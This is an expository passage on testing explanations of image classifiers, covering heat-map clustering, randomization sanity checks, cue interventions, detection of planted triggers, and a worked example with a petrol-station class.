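Random groups help to judge a difference between two class averages. The researcher pools both classes, deals the photographs at random into groups of the original sizes, averages each group and repeats this a hundred times or so. If a pixel has standard deviation σ in the pooled photographs, the difference between two random groups of n₁ and n₂ photographs is typically about

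σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

A real difference many times larger than this is unlikely to be chance. It could still come from how people collected the photographs, because random groups also mix the sources.

### Clustering the explanations

Clusters of photographs show what kinds of picture a class contains, but a classifier may treat several kinds alike. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) instead clustered heat maps that explain a classifier's decisions. They made a map for every photograph using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of the class score back through the classifier to the pixels. They then shrank the maps to the same small size and grouped similar ones. A large jump between neighbouring numbers in a series produced by the clustering method suggests how many well-separated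 clusters there are. A person then had to inspect only a few clusters instead of thousands of maps.

They tried this on two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that takes a weighted sum of statistics calculated from small patches. On horses, the two had nearly the same average precision, a common measure of accuracy, with 81.6 percent for the network and 80.5 percent for the older classifier.

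The older classifier's heat maps for horses fell into four clusters. One marked the horse and rider, and another marked hurdles and other surroundings. The remaining two marked a copyright tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, which nobody had noticed. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse photographs, the older classifier's evidence for "horse" became much weaker, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

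The neural network was also flawed, because it used plain blue strips at the borders of images as evidence for "aeroplane". It accepts only square images, so the researchers had filled the borders of other photographs by repeating the edge pixels, which usually produced these strips in aeroplane photographs. Researchers had looked through heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing the problem. Clustering exposed it, and when the researchers changed how they filled the borders, the network's output changed strongly.

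This method suits tags and borders because they appear in predictable places. A cue whose position varies between photographs, or a property such as blur that covers the whole photograph, may not produce a distinct cluster. Any mistakes in the heat maps also carry over to the clusters. In both cases, changing the photographs provided the evidence that the classifier used the cue.

### Randomizing the weights

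A picture of what a network has learned should change if someone destroys what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the last to the first, and compared the new heat maps with the originals after each step. In another version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others unchanged.

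When layers were made random, maps made from the plain gradient changed, and so did GradCAM's. Guided backpropagation, which traces the gradient backwards but drops negative values at every unit, gave almost the same maps however many layers were random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without using a network or training data. A map that outlines a bird can therefore look convincing even if it contains almost no information about the network.

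For two other methods, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured the change. The bird stayed visible in the maps after they had randomized several blocks of layers, but the signs of the values no longer matched those in the original map, and the correlation fell to zero almost at once. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) defines the change as one minus the absolute correlation, so a map counts as unchanged even if every value switches sign.

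*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that the randomization test works for any kind of explanation whose similarity can be measured. For example, a researcher can repeat activation maximization on a random network. Class averages made from pixels always fail the test because they don't depend on the weights. Heap and colleagues made a similar comparison in language models and found that descriptions of random networks' features can score about as well as descriptions of trained networks' features.

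### Objections to weight randomization

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome of these checks depends on the task. A photograph of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct heat map for a trained network marks the digit, and a map for a random network may mark it too. In that case, the similarity between the maps doesn't show that the method ignores the network's weights.

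Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks for which the correct map would look different. In one, a network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image combined two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave different maps for trained and random networks, and the trained network's maps marked the right object. So guided backpropagation can respond to the weights, but someone who uses it on ordinary photographs of single objects still can't tell from the maps whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also warn that if both good and bad methods pass the test on suitable tasks, it may be too weak to choose between them.

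*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that pure noise scores very well on these checks. The usual measure of similarity between two maps includes their covariance, which is zero on average for independent noise. A program that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore seem highly sensitive to the weights. Running the program twice on the same network would reveal the problem, because those two maps would also differ. Repeating the run would not reveal the noise in a gradient map, because that noise stays the same until the weights change.

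They also explain why an accurate map should sometimes stay the same when layers are randomized. Suppose the first twelve layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake. The lake then cannot affect the output, whatever the later layers do, so an accurate map leaves it blank both before and after the later layers are randomized. Some networks also have connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, one such network, the scores for the 1,000 classes before and after randomizing a layer were clearly correlated, so much of the network's behaviour had not changed either. This objection applies to partial randomization and is much weaker when every weight is random.

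The rankings from the two kinds of test can conflict. When Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map marked as important, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the fall in the network's output better than the gradient methods that had passed weight randomization. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the result depends on how researchers draw the random weights. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), another review, describes sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. It is reasonable to treat a picture that stays the same when all the weights are random as poor evidence about the network, but a picture that changes still needs other checks.

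### Shuffling the labels

In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it was more than 95 percent accurate on the shuffled labels. Since the labels were random, the network could only memorize them, and its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. They compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence.

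If an explanation of medical scans stays the same when the diagnoses are assigned at random, it can't show how the scans relate to the diagnoses. But like Wu and Zhang's control for their criminality classifier, this test can't rule out a confound. Heat maps that mark a copyright tag in horse photos would probably pass, because they would change once the labels were random and the tag no longer predicted anything.

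This check also takes the most time and effort. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) notes that a network takes a long time to learn random labels and needs specially adjusted training settings. It makes sense to run this check once to evaluate a new explanation method, but rarely for each picture.

### Feeding the picture back and predicting responses

A feature visualization is an image, so a researcher can give it to the network and compare the activations it produces in each layer with those produced by real photographs, as Geirhos and colleagues did. The simplest version compares only the activation of the unit being visualized. If the visualization activates that unit five times as strongly as any photograph does, it shows a part of the unit's range that photographs don't reach.

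Predicting a unit's activations tests the viewer's interpretation as well as the picture. The researcher chooses inputs that were not used to make the picture and writes down which should activate the unit more before measuring the activations. The inputs should cover the unit's whole activation range, because people's scores fell close to chance when photographs were slightly less extreme. A second group should make the same predictions without seeing the picture, since people in the experiment with covered photographs could guess many of the answers without one.

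### Changing the pictured cue

To find out whether a network uses a cue, the most direct method is to change the cue and leave everything else alone. The researcher takes real inputs and makes two copies of each. One copy lacks the cue, and the other has an edit of the same size somewhere unimportant. If s is the class score, the effect of the cue is

average of s(control copy) − average of s(copy without the cue).

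The control is needed because painting over any part of a photograph can lower the score. It's also best to report how both the score and the label change, which Leuner did not do in the test with altered portraits.

Removing a cue from an input can fail to show that a unit responds to it if another cue in the input also activates the unit. For example, a unit might output the larger of its responses to a shop front and to rows of fruit. Removing the fruit from a photograph that also shows the shop front will then hardly change the output. Researchers should therefore also test the effect of adding the cue to other inputs.

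In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) define a spurious score that measures how much a network relies on a cue. They take images that lack the cue and that the network doesn't assign to the class associated with it. They then add the cue, and the score is the share of these images that the network now assigns to that class. If adding a hospital's tag moves 430 of 500 X-rays into the class "before puberty", the score is 0.86. They treated a network as reliant on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class they tested.

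Researchers can also intervene inside the network, which avoids unnatural edits to the photograph. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) rewrites a network's activations as a combination of features. For seven ImageNet classes, it identified a feature for a misleading cue, such as graffiti for "freight car". Removing the feature made the network rely less on the cue, with little loss of accuracy. But earlier work had reported misleading cues in these classes, and the researchers chose photographs that contained them. The experiment therefore confirms suspected cues but provides little evidence that the method can find unsuspected ones.

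### Planting a cue

Researchers test whether an explanation can reveal an unsuspected cue by planting one themselves, so that they know the right answer. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put photographs of birds on a background of sky and dogs on a bamboo forest. The network they trained on these images was 97 percent accurate on backgrounds with no animal, so it had learned the backgrounds.

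Fifty-four people used heat maps to judge whether a company should sell a classifier of dog breeds. They did not firmly reject a classifier that relied on backgrounds, even though the heat maps marked the backgrounds. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), its median rating was 2 with two kinds of heat map and 3 with a third. A sound classifier got 4 with the first two kinds and 3 with the third. Most participants noticed that the maps marked the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended the classifier anyway. Participants firmly rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels, mostly because its predictions were visibly wrong.

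The 2022 study made the task more realistic by not telling everyone that a cue might have been planted. The cues, planted in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs, were a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Heat maps usually marked the tag if the researchers examined images that contained it, but they rarely revealed the blur.

The maps also gave false alarms. For photographs of dogs with a tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Networks that relied on the tag scored 0.71 to 0.88, depending on the heat-map method, while sound networks, which ignored it, scored 0.73 to 0.81. A tag stands out in a heat map partly because it has sharp edges.

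Two hundred people then rated classifiers of dog breeds on the same 5-point scale. Besides SmoothGrad heat maps, they used TCAV, which measures how strongly a named concept such as "tag" affects a class score, or a list of the training images that had most influenced a prediction. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning |
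|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only TCAV led people to reject the reliant model, and only when they had been warned. TCAV also requires the user to name the suspected cue first. The training images produced the same rating in every case. These explanations worked best for confirming a suspicion, which an intervention test can do more directly.

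### Can feature visualization find a planted cue?

Unlike heat maps, activation maximization doesn't require photographs that contain the cue, so it might reveal a cue that appears in none of the researcher's data. To test this, Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 triggers in ResNet50, each of which made the network give a particular wrong label (*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, 2023). Four were small patches, such as a smiley face, four were styles that covered the whole picture, such as wood grain, and four were ordinary objects. A photograph containing a fork, for example, could get the label "cicada". The researchers altered or relabelled between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 1,500 training images for each trigger, then trained the network for two more rounds.

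The researchers then made pictures of the target classes with nine methods. For each method, 100 people saw its ten best pictures for a trigger and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. With the best method, people were right 49 percent of the time. It produced adversarial patches, synthetic images that change a network's answer when pasted into a photograph, and used an image generator to make them recognizable.

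The standard method of feature visualization, which adjusts the waves that make up an image, had no convincing success. Another version, which uses a small network to calculate each pixel's colour from its position, was among the best methods when applied to the class score. Both versions maximize the same score, so the difference came from how they constrain the image. Pictures of ten units inside the network were less useful than pictures of the class, perhaps because a trigger activates many units together and most of the ten pictures showed unrelated things.

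No method helped people find the styles. Showing the pictures from all nine methods together gave the highest average, but not by a significant margin. A separate test applied 16 heat-map methods to images that already contained a trigger, and most barely outperformed an edge detector at marking it.

Entrants in a competition the following year tried to improve on these results. Casper, Yun and colleagues report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) that one entry, RFLA-Gen2, beat the 49 percent record with an improved patch generator. Entrants also tried to identify four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

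| Method | How it works | Secret triggers found | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Trains an image generator to make patches | 4 of 4 | None |
| TextCAVs | Tests the network's sensitivity to a list of words | 4 of 4 | None |
| Prototype Generation | Feature visualization with weak constraints | 3 of 4 | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Makes a patch, describes it in words and redraws it | 3 of 4 | Basket |
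| SNAFUE | Searches real images for ones that act like a patch | 1 of 4 | Barrel, white dog, boxing gloves |

Feature visualization did well here, but only after its designers changed what they maximized. Maximizing the class score tended to produce the ordinary features of the class and hide the trigger. This is the problem of missing facets again, with the trigger as the weaker facet. SNAFUE's result for the class "punching bag", which was boxing gloves, may be the same kind of mistake, since boxing gloves are probably an ordinary cue for that class.

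Both entries that found all four triggers compared the altered network with an unaltered one. That is sensible in a competition, but an auditor who receives a network from a company usually has no unaltered copy. Casper and colleagues note that planted triggers tend to create unusually strong associations, so real flaws may be harder to find.

Newer tests are starting to cover models that combine images and text. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) trains such models on synthetic images in which the researchers control how strongly each feature predicts the answer. It compares a score for each concept with the measured effect of changing that concept. For OpenFlamingo-4B, the correlation was above 0.6 for every pair of features except two that involved position in the image. A correlation of 0.6 accounts for 36 percent of the variation,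 so these scores can help researchers choose which cues to test but can't replace testing them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes finding misleading cues as a significant challenge, noting for example that sparse autoencoders often find nothing when inputs differ from the training data.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into 100 kinds of place. Its designers trained it on 1,000 photographs of each kind for 50 passes, so the network processed 5 million images. A researcher has two pictures for the class "petrol station". The class average is a grey haze with a pale band across the top. The feature visualization is full of glowing price signs.

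The checks that need the least compute come first, because a failure in an early check can change what the later ones need to test. One run means passing one image through the network. Runs in steps 4 and 7 take more compute than the others because they also trace gradients backwards.

| Step | Check | Runs | People's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spread and clusters | None | Minutes |
| 2 | Averages of random groups | None | Minutes |
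| 3 | Feeding the picture back | About 200 | Minutes |
| 4 | Random weights, ten times | 25,600 | Minutes |
| 5 | Predictions for 200 pairs of photographs | 400 | About 3 hours |
| 6 | Changing the cue | 4,000 | 3 to 4 hours |
| 7 | Shuffled labels | At least 5 million | Hours of adjusting settings |

**Step 1.** On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the photographs average 0.48 in brightness, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Clustering divides them into 600 daytime scenes that average 0.70 and 400 night scenes that average 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.08 within each group. Only about 10 of the 1,000 photographs are within 0.05 of the overall average, so the grey haze of the class average shows neither day nor night. The variance within the groups is 8 percent of the total, far below the 36 percent expected if clustering had only cut a single bell curve in half. The researcher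 replaces the class average with two averages and then analyses the groups separately.

The pale band at the top of the average of the daytime petrol station photographs looks like the roof over the pumps. A researcher draws 600 daytime photographs at random from all 100 classes, averages them, and repeats this 20 times. Every average has the same band, because the sky is usually at the top of a photograph. The band therefore isn't evidence about petrol stations.

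**Step 3.** The feature visualization gets a class score of 60, while no photograph scores above 25. Its middle-layer activations are barely more similar to those of petrol station photographs than a beach photograph's are. The picture fails this check, so the researcher treats the role of price signs as only a hypothesis.

In step 4, the researcher repeats activation maximization on ten networks with random weights, running 2,560 steps on each. None of the resulting images contains a sign, so the signs come from training, but this doesn't show how the network uses them.

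**Step 5.** Five people see the visualization and predict which of two new photographs of petrol stations has the higher class score. They are right for 51 percent of the daytime pairs and 68 percent of the night pairs. People who haven't seen it are right about half the time for both. The visualization seems to help people predict scores for night scenes but hardly at all for daytime ones.

**Step 6.** The researcher takes 1,000 new photographs that each show a price sign, 600 by day and 400 at night. An editing program paints over the sign in one copy of each photograph and over an equally large area elsewhere in another copy. A person checks the edits.

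| Photographs | Labels changed without the sign | Labels changed by the control edit |
|---|---|---|
| 600 by day | 3 | 3 |
| 400 at night | 27 | 7 |
| All 1,000 | 30 | 10 |

Removing the sign changes 3 percent of all decisions, while the control edit changes 1 percent. The overall figure combines day and night photographs, as the class average did. By day, the sign makes no difference to the labels. At night, removing it changes 20 more labels than the control edit does, or 5 percent. The researcher then pastes a price sign into 500 night photographs of other places, and the network changes the label of 40 to "petrol station". This gives a spurious score of 0.08, just under the limit of 0.1 for a sound network.

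The network does use price signs, mostly at night, but its decisions seldom depend on them. Someone who relied only on the feature visualization would have expected almost every decision to depend on the signs.

**Step 7.** The researcher skips this step. Shuffling the labels could show that the picture depends on them, but step 6 has already measured how the sign affects the trained network, with less than a thousandth as many runs. If the researcher had had time for only one check of whether the network uses the sign, it should have been step 6, with day and night counted separately.
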